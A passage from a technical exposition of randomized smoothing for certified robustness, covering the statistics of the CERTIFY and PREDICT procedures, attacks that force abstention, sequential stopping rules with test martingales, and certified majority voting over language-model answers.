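The bound is too high only if the class received unusually many votes, which happens with probability at most α. For example, if 900 of 1,000 votes go to the guessed class and α = 0.001, p_low is about 0.87. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.28. Using the observed share of 0.9 would give 0.32, but a radius computed that way would be too large in about half of all runs.

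The radius formula comes from a more general theorem, in which g keeps its answer for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

CERTIFY uses the conservative bound p_B = 1 − p_A, which assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class and simplifies R to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues chose this bound because they found that most of the remaining votes usually went to one class.

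### Why the guess needs its own sample

If the same votes were used to pick the class and bound its probability, the lower bound would exceed the true probability too often, because the leading class's share of the votes tends to be higher than its true probability. Suppose ten classes each have probability 0.1 and n = 100. The bound exceeds 0.1 in about 0.08% of runs for a class chosen in advance, but in about 0.8% for whichever class leads.

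CERTIFY would abstain in that example anyway, since the bound would be far below 1/2. The worst case for CERTIFY is two equally likely classes, where reusing the votes would roughly double the error rate. With a fresh second sample, CERTIFY guesses the class before the count begins, so the ordinary binomial bound applies.

The first sample can be small because a wrong guess does little harm. If the guessed class is not the most likely one, its probability is at most 1/2, so CERTIFY abstains with probability at least 1 − α.

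### Two different questions

PREDICT tests whether p_A is above p_B, while CERTIFY tests whether p_A is above 1/2. In the earlier example with α = 0.001, PREDICT returned "husky" on 40 of 100 votes against 12 for "wolf". If CERTIFY had selected "husky" and then drawn the same counts, its lower bound on p_A would be about 0.25, so it would abstain.

g may still be robust despite that abstention. If the true probabilities of the top two classes were 0.40 and 0.12, the general formula would give a radius of 0.46σ. CERTIFY can't certify that radius because its bound allows the runner-up to have all of the remaining 60%.

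Conversely, on a 66 to 34 vote split, CERTIFY returns the leading class with a radius of about 0.004σ, while PREDICT abstains. CERTIFY needs one fewer vote because it has already picked its class and can therefore use a one-sided test.

### Abstention near the edge of the radius

A certified radius rules out any perturbation that would push p_A below the probability of another class. It allows perturbations that leave p_A barely ahead. The proof of the radius theorem also shows how far p_A can fall. After a perturbation of length d, it is at least

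Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

The worst case is a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The region that the base classifier assigns to other classes then lies entirely on the side toward which the perturbation moves the noisy copies, so the shift puts as many copies as possible in that region.

Take two classes with p_A = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The full radius is 0.32. The table gives PREDICT's abstention rate in the worst case:

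| Length of perturbation | Lowest possible p_A | Abstains with n = 100 | Abstains with n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | practically never | practically never |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | under 0.1% | practically never |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 33% | practically never |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 87% | practically never |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 99.6% | 0.07% |
| 0.31 | 0.517 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 0.32 | 0.501 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

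With 100 votes, an attacker can make PREDICT abstain most of the time by shifting the image by 0.25, which is well inside the certified radius. More votes narrow the range of shifts that cause frequent abstention but can't eliminate it, because p_A can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 near the edge of the radius.

The attacker still can't reliably force a different class this way. If the radius is valid, g's answer at the perturbed input is the same as at the original, and PREDICT returns a different class with probability at most α. The radius is invalid with probability at most α. So if the attacker chooses a perturbation inside the radius without knowing PREDICT's noise, the probability that PREDICT returns a class other than the certified one is at most 2α, or 0.2% here.

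These abstention rates are exact for a flat boundary and upper limits for any other. With a neural network's boundaries, p_A may fall more slowly or not at all. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier on the number line that returns class −1 in an interval around zero and class 1 everywhere else. They choose the interval so that, under the noise, class 1 is only slightly more likely than class −1 at zero, which makes the certified radius there tiny. Moving away from zero makes class 1 more likely, so g always returns class 1, and PREDICT abstains less often on a perturbed input than at zero.

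### Certifying a margin

Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy without working it out: certify a smaller radius within which the most likely class keeps a lead of some minimum size. For two classes, this takes one line of algebra. To keep p_A at or above a threshold t, we need

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) ≥ t,

and solving for d gives

d ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

Setting t = 1/2 gives the ordinary radius, because Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0. A higher t subtracts σΦ⁻¹(t) from it.

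The right t depends on how many votes PREDICT will draw. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, the leading class needs 67 votes, and it gets them half of the time when its probability is about 0.664. With n = 10,000, it needs 5,166 votes, and the corresponding probability is about 0.517. For the same example, the reduced radii are:

| Votes, n | At least a 50% chance of an answer | At least 90% | At least 99% |
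|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The reduction in radius is the same for every input, whatever its p_A. For PREDICT to have an even chance of answering, the reduction is about 0.42σ with 100 votes and 0.04σ with 10,000. An input whose ordinary radius is below 0.42σ therefore has no protected zone with 100 votes.

In practice p_A is unknown, so the user would substitute the lower bound p_low from CERTIFY, and the calculation needs no new samples or retraining. It also remains valid with more than two classes, because if the votes outside the leading class are split among several others, the runner-up gets fewer of them and PREDICT is more likely to return an answer.

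This adjustment matters most for the sample sizes Cohen and colleagues recommend. They certify with 100,000 votes, which gives a radius close to the true one, but consider 100 votes enough for prediction. The certified radius then extends far beyond the zone where PREDICT reliably answers.

Some forms of smoothing avoid the problem by not sampling. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) defends against an attacker who can change anything within one small patch of the image. The base classifier receives only one narrow band of columns at a time, and a CIFAR-10 image has 32 possible bands. Running the classifier on all 32 gives the exact vote shares, so there is no sampling error and no need for a significance test. This doesn't work for Gaussian noise, which has far too many possible values to enumerate.

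### Accuracy under attack and the number of votes

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. Their attack lowers the average score that the base classifier gives the correct class across many noisy copies of an image. This average is closer to what determines g's answer than the target of earlier attacks, which looked for an image that the base classifier misclassifies under typical noise. The attack became stronger as they averaged over more copies, up to 128, after which they saw no noticeable improvement.

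Salman and colleagues then varied n, the number of votes PREDICT draws on the attacked images. Accuracy rose with n, which they attribute to fewer abstentions. They count an abstention as a failure, so part of the attack's success with few votes came from making PREDICT abstain. That fits the calculation above, but the evidence is indirect because they designed the attack to cause misclassification, and their accuracy curves don't separate abstentions from wrong answers.

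Salman and colleagues also describe α in a way that leaves out abstention, the same slip as in the code comment quoted earlier.

Their main contribution is a training method that may also make abstention harder to force. For each training image, they find a perturbation that fools the smoothed classifier, add noise to the result, and train the base classifier to label it correctly. With this training, CERTIFY abstained less often on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. For the classifiers with the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, the abstention rate fell from 8.0% to 1.7% and certified accuracy rose from 61% to 73%. For those with the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, the abstention rate fell from 29.5% to 5.8% and certified accuracy rose from 22% to 38%. Larger certified radii leave more room for the margin, but Salman and colleagues did not measure how often an attacker could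 still force an abstention.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, seem to find the opposite effect of n. Their smoothed ImageNet classifiers were more robust with fewer votes when attacked on 200 images with three black-box methods, which use only the returned class, and up to 2,000 queries per image. They also start from the gap between g and the classifier that people can run, and note that this classifier can give different answers on repeated calls with the same image near g's boundary.

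The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in two ways. First, the attack of Salman and colleagues uses the network's internals and does its own averaging, so a small n does not hinder it. A black-box attack has to locate the boundary from the returned classes, which are too erratic for an accurate search when there are few votes. Second, Maho and colleagues use a plain majority vote that never abstains on a close count. With PREDICT, most of the erratic answers near the boundary would become abstentions, so the robustness Maho and colleagues measured may not carry over.

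The black-box attacks also needed perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radius. This doesn't rule out shorter adversarial perturbations. An attacker with access to the network could find much shorter ones, and a perturbation that only has to cause abstention can be shorter still.

Maho and colleagues count an input to a classifier with random answers as adversarial only if the classifier returns a wrong class with at least some chosen probability. An attacker who wants a reliable error must therefore move the input past g's boundary. If the classifier takes a majority of 100 votes, an 80% error rate requires moving only about 0.1σ past it. PREDICT returns a class only if its lead is statistically significant, so with 100 votes even a 50% error rate requires moving at least 0.42σ past the boundary. Together with the 0.42σ on the near side, this makes a band at least 0.84σ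 wide in which PREDICT abstains more often than not. With 10,000 votes, the minimum width falls to about 0.08σ.

### Attacks on availability

Whether forced abstention matters depends on what the system does next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, study systems that try to certify each prediction as it is made and hand the input to a fallback when they can't. The fallback could be a simpler model, a slower certifier or a person. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, the average cost per input is

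cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

They estimate that a human takes about a thousand times as long as a model. At that ratio, the average time per input is 11 times the model's own when 1% of inputs go to a person and 951 times when 95% do, so a review team sized for the first case can't handle the second.

The attack plants a backdoor during training. The model behaves normally until the attacker adds a trigger to an input, which makes certification fail whether or not the predicted class is right. In the experiments, the trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the image. In one experiment with handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.05, the system certified 94.1% of the clean images and none of those with the trigger. The model still classified 98.6% of the triggered images correctly, so testing its accuracy on them would not have revealed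 the problem.

The attacker controlled the whole training process in that experiment. Lorenz and colleagues also tried a weaker attack that only adds mislabeled images with the trigger, equal to 1% of the training set. On German traffic signs, this reduced the share of triggered images that were certified from 63.1% to 17.5% for a network trained on attacked examples. In their abstract, they attribute a drop of up to 95 percentage points to 1% of poisoned data, but that figure comes from the stronger attack. The largest drop they report with poisoned data alone is about 85 points.

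None of these experiments used randomized smoothing. The certifiers instead compute layer-by-layer bounds on a network's output. Lorenz and colleagues only conjecture that similar backdoors would work against smoothing. Their attack also requires access to the training data or the training process, whereas the attack Cohen and colleagues describe requires only a change to the input.

A smoothed classifier would be easier to force into abstaining if it ran CERTIFY on every input instead of PREDICT. Moving the input by a distance d can reduce its true radius from R to R − d. If the system answers only when it certifies a radius of at least r, a perturbation slightly longer than R − r can make it abstain, even with unlimited votes. For an input with R = 0.32 and a required radius of 0.20, a shift of just over 0.12 can be enough.

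Lorenz and colleagues tested three existing backdoor defenses, and two failed to detect the backdoor. The third, which removes inactive neurons, raised the share of triggered digits certified from 15.6% to at most 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean digits. They conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the full load, and that a worst-case limit on how often an attacker can force abstention would help greatly.

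The margin radius provides such a limit for PREDICT, but only against short perturbations. Painting a 4 by 4 square white on a black background changes 16 pixels by 1 each, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 4. That is more than ten times the full radius in the example above, so the margin would give no protection against this trigger.

### Is a forced abstention safer than a forced error?

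Many researchers treat abstention as a successful defense. *Playing it Safe* (2019) trains classifiers with an abstain option and counts an attack as successful only if the classifier returns a wrong class. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) requires an attack on a smoothed classifier g to change g's answer, so a perturbation that only makes PREDICT abstain doesn't count.

This is reasonable when someone can handle the abstention in time. If a medical classifier abstains on a scan and a doctor then reads it, the attacker has caused a delay instead of a wrong diagnosis. The operator also knows that something needs attention, whereas a wrong class looks like any other answer.

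Abstention is less safe when the fallback is weak or slow. In one example from Lorenz and colleagues, a self-driving car prompts the driver to take over when it can't reliably read a traffic sign, so a sticker on the sign could disable self-driving for every car that passes. In another, an app store sends uncertain cases to human malware reviewers. An attacker who puts the trigger in a software library that many apps use creates a backlog that also delays harmless apps and security updates.

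The default action after an abstention can give the attacker the same result as a wrong answer. If an email filter delivers every message it can't classify, a spammer can get a message delivered by forcing an abstention. The filter could block such messages instead, but then anyone able to alter a legitimate message in transit could force an abstention to stop it from arriving.

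## What happens when the test is repeated, stopped early or applied to many outputs?

α limits the error of a single call to PREDICT, with a sample size fixed in advance. The simplest fallback after an abstention is to call PREDICT again with fresh noise, but a user who keeps calling until it returns a class loses the guarantee.

With n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class about once in 920 calls on the earlier input with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A user who reruns it until it returns a class draws about 92,000 votes on average and gets the wrong class 19% of the time. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the error rate is about 46%, and it approaches one half as the gap between the probabilities closes. Each call discards the votes from earlier calls. On the first input, a single planned test on 92,000 votes would return the right class more than 99% of the time and the wrong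 one at most 0.1% of the time.

Limiting the number of reruns restores a weaker guarantee. Each run returns a wrong class with probability at most α, so the probability that at least one of r runs does so is at most rα. A user who allows ten runs and wants a total error of at most 0.001 must lower α from 0.001 to 0.0001, which raises the votes needed from 67 to 70 out of 100.

### Testing after every vote

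A user can instead keep the old votes, which takes less sampling, and test again after each new one. This also inflates the error rate, because the lead fluctuates and each test is another chance for it to cross the threshold. With two equally likely classes and α = 0.05, a user who tests after every vote declares a winner within the first 20 votes in 10.7% of runs.

At α = 0.001, the error grows more slowly, by roughly one percentage point for each tenfold increase in the number of votes. By 10,000 votes it is around 3%, or thirty times α. With no limit on the number of votes, a false winner is certain. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random walks, implies that the lead between two equally likely classes after m votes eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √m, and the test requires a lead of only about 3.29 × √m.

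### Many inputs

Errors also add up across different inputs. If a user classifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong classes is at most ten. The true number is usually far lower, because few images are close to a tie, but the guarantee can't rule out ten.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by 10,000 to give 99.9% confidence that none of the 10,000 answers is wrong. By the earlier sample-size formula, each image then needs about 2.6 times as many votes for an even chance of an answer. If the user keeps n = 100, the leading class needs 77 votes instead of 67. The correction doesn't assume that errors are independent, so it remains valid if all images share the same noise samples. Shared noise doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it can make them occur together.

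### Evidence that stays valid at every moment

A user can stop early without losing the guarantee if the test allows for every possible stopping time from the start. One way to do this is to use a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all of the intervals contain the true value. The guarantee for an ordinary 99.9% interval applies to only one sample size.

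A test martingale does the same job for a hypothesis test. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next vote equals the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. Wealth can never fall below zero. Ville's inequality then states that

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

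Early stopping is safe because the bound limits the chance of ever reaching the threshold, at any point in the test. Similarly, a gambler at a fair table has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000, no matter how long the game lasts or when the gambler leaves.

Suppose the gambler stakes 20% of the current wealth on class 1 each time class 1 or class 2 gets a vote. A vote for class 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a vote for class 2 multiplies it by 0.8. If the classes are equally likely, the expected multiplier is 1. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, wealth grows by about 2% per vote and typically reaches $1,000 after about 340 votes.

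The best stake depends on the gap between the classes, which the user doesn't know. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, avoid choosing one by spreading the initial dollar evenly over all possible shares q of class 1 and letting each part of the dollar bet as if its q were true. The total wealth is then

W = 2^m × ∫ q^(n_A) (1 − q)^(n_B) dq = 2^m × n_A! n_B! / (m + 1)!,

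where the integral runs from 0 to 1. "PPR" stands for prior-posterior ratio, because W also equals the ratio of a uniform prior density to the updated density at q = 1/2.

### The PPR-1v1 stopping rule

The rule of Jain and colleagues for K classes is called PPR-1v1, short for "one versus one". After every vote, it works as follows:

1. Find the leading class and the runner-up, with counts n_A and n_B.
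2. Compute W from those two counts.
3. If W is at least (K − 1)/α, stop and return the leading class. Otherwise, draw another vote.

In the husky example, 40 votes against 12 give a W of about 412. With seven classes and α = 0.001, W must reach 6,000, so sampling continues. PREDICT would have returned "husky" from the same counts.

In principle, the rule runs a test for every pair of classes, and a class must win all of its tests. Checking the leader against the runner-up is enough because the leader's wealth is smallest against the rival with the most votes. A wrong class can win only if it beats g(x) in the test between the two. Each of the K − 1 wrong classes does so with probability at most α/(K − 1), so the total error probability is at most α.

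PREDICT needs no such correction, because only one class can lead a fixed sample. In a growing sample, different classes can lead at different times, and each adds a chance of a false win. With m = 100 and α = 0.001, the leading class needs 67 votes under PREDICT and 71 under PPR-1v1 with two classes. With 1,000 classes, the correction raises the PPR-1v1 requirement to 78.

The higher threshold allows the sample size to adapt to the input. The table compares PREDICT's sample sizes from the earlier formula with a similar approximation of the typical number of votes that PPR-1v1 draws with two classes and α = 0.001.

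| p_A and p_B | PREDICT, abstains 10% of the time | PREDICT, abstains 1% of the time | PPR-1v1, typical number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 58 | 88 | 46 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 520 | 790 | 490 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 52,000 | 79,000 | 61,000 |

The user would have to know the gap in advance to get the PREDICT figures. PPR-1v1 stops after a few dozen votes on the clear input and continues on the close one. It abstains only if the top two classes tie exactly or the user sets a limit, which does not weaken the error bound. If 1,000 classes are possible, the 490 votes in the second row increase to about 840.

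### Why pairs beat one class against the rest

The obvious alternative is to compute a confidence interval for every class's probability from all n votes, and stop when the leading class's interval lies entirely above the others. Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches and an earlier method by Shah and colleagues (2020) at an error level of 0.01. The table shows the average number of votes each method needed.

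| True probabilities | PPR, pairs | PPR, one against the rest | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, and two of 0.25 | 218 | 262 | 1,344 |
| 0.2, and eight of 0.1 | 789 | 1,201 | 5,082 |
| 0.1, and eighteen of 0.05 | 1,840 | 2,850 | 12,015 |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.12, and two of 0.1 | 33,660 | 38,001 | 155,277 |

Separate intervals for the leader and the runner-up require more votes than a direct comparison of the two, because they must allow for the maximum overestimate of the leader's share and the maximum underestimate of the runner-up's at the same time. A direct comparison allows only for the error in the difference. For probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the standard errors of the two shares add up to 0.70/√n, while the standard error of their difference is 0.54/√n. The required sample grows with the square of these numbers, so separate intervals should need about 1.7 times as many votes.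 The measured ratio is 1.5.

Jain and colleagues prove that, for Shah and colleagues' method and one other, the pairwise version never stops later than the one-against-the-rest version on the same sequence of votes. They only conjecture this for PPR, having checked it for sequences of up to 200 votes. They also prove that the expected number of votes under PPR-1v1 approaches the theoretical minimum as α approaches zero, but the gap can be substantial when α is 0.01 or 0.001.

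### Early stopping in randomized smoothing

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) applies confidence sequences to certification. Researchers usually draw 100,000 votes for every image. Ten votes may be enough to show that one image can't be certified at the desired radius, but for another, 100,000 may be too few. The user then can't run another test, because the first one used the whole error budget α.

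Voráček gives two constructions. One computes an ordinary interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and allows the interval at 2^k votes an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to α. Computing intervals this rarely loses little precision, because an interval from 1,024 votes is nearly as narrow as one from 1,500. Voráček proves that the width after t votes shrinks in proportion to √((log(1/α) + log log t)/t), which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Computing an interval at every vote and dividing α among them by the usual formulas would give log t in place of log log t.

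The other construction uses betting and updates after every vote. Voráček's bound on its width contains log t, so the construction is worse in theory, but it needed fewer votes in most of his experiments. The table gives the average number of votes needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiable at a given radius. The baseline is a method by Horváth and colleagues (2022), which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes in turn and gives each attempt a quarter of α.

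| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

At radius 0.5, the betting method cut the time per image from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. In another experiment, Voráček kept sampling until a two-sided interval for the class probability was narrower than 0.01. Both of his methods needed just under 200,000 votes, compared with about 769,000 for the baseline.

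Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound for fixed samples. With 100 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, the ordinary lower bound is 0.933, so the true error is zero whenever p_A is higher. His version uses an extra random number to make the error exactly α for every p_A. If that number falls in the middle of its range, the bound in this example rises to 0.940.

These results concern certification, so the experiments test whether one class's probability exceeds a known threshold of at least one half. PREDICT instead tests whether one class is more likely than another, but it can use the same schedule of checks. A user can run its test each time the vote count reaches 2^k, at level α/(k(k + 1)), and the total error is at most α for any number of classes. If all of the first 1,024 votes go to two classes, the leader needs a lead of about 142 votes at that check, compared with about 188 for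 PPR-1v1 with 1,000 possible classes. With many classes, running the fixed-sample test occasionally can therefore take fewer votes than continuous betting.

### Voting among language-model answers

Users of language models face the same stopping problem with self-consistency, a method that samples many solutions to one question and returns the most common final answer. The randomness in the model's sampling takes the place of the Gaussian noise, and each extra vote requires generating another solution.

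Many stopping rules in use have no error guarantee. *BARS* (2026) describes one that stops once the last few answers agree, with windows of two to four answers. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this rule with a window of four returns the less likely answer about 21% of the time.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, treat the vote as an attempt to find the mode, the model's most likely answer. Their stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, again accumulates betting wealth and averages over the possible probabilities of the leading answer. For n votes and an error level ε, it stops at a lead of roughly

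√(2n × (log(1/ε) + ½ log n)).

With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is about 43 votes, almost the same as the 42 that PPR-1v1 requires with two classes.

A free-form question has no fixed list of possible answers, so the factor K − 1 in PPR-1v1 is unknown. Jain and colleagues suggest giving each new answer a smaller share of the error budget than the one before. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on the number of answers by testing a single target answer that the user fixes before the vote. The target only has to be more likely than every other answer, including those that haven't appeared yet, and doesn't need a majority.

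CITE splits the error level ε into three equal parts, one for each of these calculations:

- The betting wealth for the target against the current runner-up must reach 3/ε.
- A confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the target's probability that holds at all times.
- A separate formula gives an upper bound on the probability of any single unseen answer. After t votes, it is the smallest u for which (1 − u)^t / u ≤ ε/3.

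The procedure stops when the wealth is high enough and the lower bound for the target exceeds the upper bound for unseen answers. At ε = 0.05, that upper bound is about 0.066 after 100 votes. A target with a probability of 0.3 can therefore win against many rare answers, even if the user doesn't know how many there are.

Ota and colleagues prove that the expected number of votes depends on the target's probability and its lead but not on the number of possible answers. This is possible because CITE tests only one target, so only one answer could be falsely declared the winner. A user without a target can choose one from a separate pilot sample, as CERTIFY does. If that choice is wrong, CITE will probably never certify it, and the user must stop at some limit.

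*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed target but requires a probability above one half. Its test bets on each answer separately and certifies the first one to cross the threshold. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, sets the size of the bets, so poor scores can delay a result but can't invalidate it. The paper reports higher accuracy than CITE with less compute on average. More votes wouldn't help certify an answer with a true probability of 0.3, because the claim being tested, that its probability is above one half, is false.

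### One prompt or the whole benchmark

These guarantees assume independent votes. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, show the problem with answers that share a random element, such as an opening passage of reasoning that the model generates once and then continues in many ways. The vote then shows which answer the model favors given that passage. The user may want to know which answer it favors on average over all passages, and sampling more continuations of the same passage can't show that.

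The same problem arises when someone uses votes on individual prompts to judge a model's reliability on a whole benchmark. If ρ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt, n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating the average over prompts. This never exceeds 1/ρ.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured the correlation with Claude Haiku 4.5, drawing 30 answers per prompt. They used ten answers to select a target and the other 20 to test whether its probability was above one half. On 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K, ρ was 0.44, but the model answered so consistently that the correlation hardly mattered. On 150 harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition, ρ was 0.48, so 20 votes on one prompt provided about as much information as two independent votes.

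On AIME, the selected answer received less than half of the remaining votes on average, but the test still certified an answer on 24% of the prompts at ε = 0.05. The individual certifications were not false, and none occurred on the 101 prompts where the selected answer failed to get a majority of the remaining votes. But they don't show that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME. A corrected test, which treats each prompt's average as one observation, certified nothing when the researchers reran it on resampled sets of prompts.

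Correlation from shared reasoning, the kind that could mislead a user about a single prompt, was not measured. PREDICT draws separate noise for each vote on an image, so this correlation doesn't affect its guarantee for that image.

### A confident vote for a wrong answer

Even a valid certificate for the most likely answer doesn't make that answer correct, just as g(x) can differ from the true label. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, calculate how extra votes affect accuracy. If a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one by γ, the probability that a vote of size b returns the correct answer is at most

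exp(−bγ²/2).

With γ = 0.2, the limit is 84% for nine votes and 14% for 100. If the correct answer is the most likely one, extra votes reduce the error exponentially instead.

In one experiment, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B each answered every competition problem in MATH-500 nine times. A wrong answer received more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems with gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer received at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% of problems with gpt-4.1-mini and 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. These cases are common enough that a large lead in votes can't replace checking against known answers.

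Li and Long therefore certify the error rate on labeled examples. Their bound corrects for another form of repeated testing, in which the user repeatedly inspects the results and then picks the best prompt, number of votes or stopping rule. In random splits of their data, an ordinary bound with a nominal 5% failure rate fell below the error rate on the remaining examples up to 22.5% of the time. Their bound never did in 12,000 selections, but it is loose. For gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, it was 10.9%, while the error rate on held-out problems was 3.9%.

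### Returning the k most likely classes

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia et al., 2019) extends PREDICT to return the k most likely classes for an input, by applying the binomial test down the ranking, as far as the classes in places k and k + 1.

If the user needs only the set and not the order within it, that last comparison is enough. The two-sided p-value is then

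min(1, 2 × P(Bin(m, 1/2) ≥ n_k)), where m = n_k + n_(k+1),

and n_k is the count in place k. The earlier proof for a single winner carries over. If the returned set is wrong, it contains a class that is less likely than some class outside it, and the truncated p-value for that pair is at most α with probability at most α. Of all pairs with one class inside the set and one outside, the classes in places k and k + 1 have the largest p-value, by the same counting of vote orders as before. No correction for the number of classes or the size of the set is necessary.

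A larger set can be easier or harder to establish than a single winner. With counts of 45, 40 and 5, PREDICT abstains on the leader, but the test for k = 2 compares 40 with 5 and easily passes. In the husky example, "husky" passes alone, but the test for k = 2 compares the 12 votes for "wolf" with the 10 or 11 for the third-place class, and abstains.

### One class for every pixel

In image segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". Fischer and colleagues smooth such a model by adding noise to the whole image and counting how often the model predicts each class at each pixel. They use a small first sample to pick a candidate class for each pixel and a second sample to test it. The null hypothesis is that the candidate's probability at that pixel is at most τ, a threshold of at least one half that the user sets. If the test rejects this hypothesis,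 the procedure returns the class. Otherwise, it abstains on that pixel only.

The threshold gives every returned pixel the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). If the procedure instead computed a separate radius for each pixel and required all of them to hold, the most uncertain pixel would determine the radius for the whole image.

Fischer and colleagues correct for the number of pixels with the Bonferroni or Holm method, so the probability of at least one false rejection in the image is at most α. Neighboring pixels share the same noise, so their errors are far from independent, but neither correction requires independence.

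For an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, the Bonferroni correction divides α by about 2.1 million. With n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, a pixel needs 89 votes for its candidate class when tested alone and 98 with the correction. A pixel whose candidate class has a true probability of 0.95 would pass the single test 99.6% of the time but the corrected test only 12% of the time.

Holm's method recovers some of these pixels. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with α divided by the number of pixels that have not yet passed. Once 90% of the pixels have passed, the next one is tested at a level ten times as high as Bonferroni's, which lowers the requirement from 98 votes to 97 and raises the chance of passing from 12% to 26%. Drawing more votes recovers more pixels than Holm's method does. With n = 1,000, even the Bonferroni correction requires only about 83% of the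 votes, so a pixel with a probability of 0.95 almost always passes.

More votes can't help a pixel whose candidate class has a true probability below τ. Such pixels are likely along object edges and between similar classes. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) reduces these abstentions by returning a broader class where the narrow one is too uncertain. If the votes at a pixel split evenly between "bus" and "truck", neither can pass the test, but "vehicle" can.
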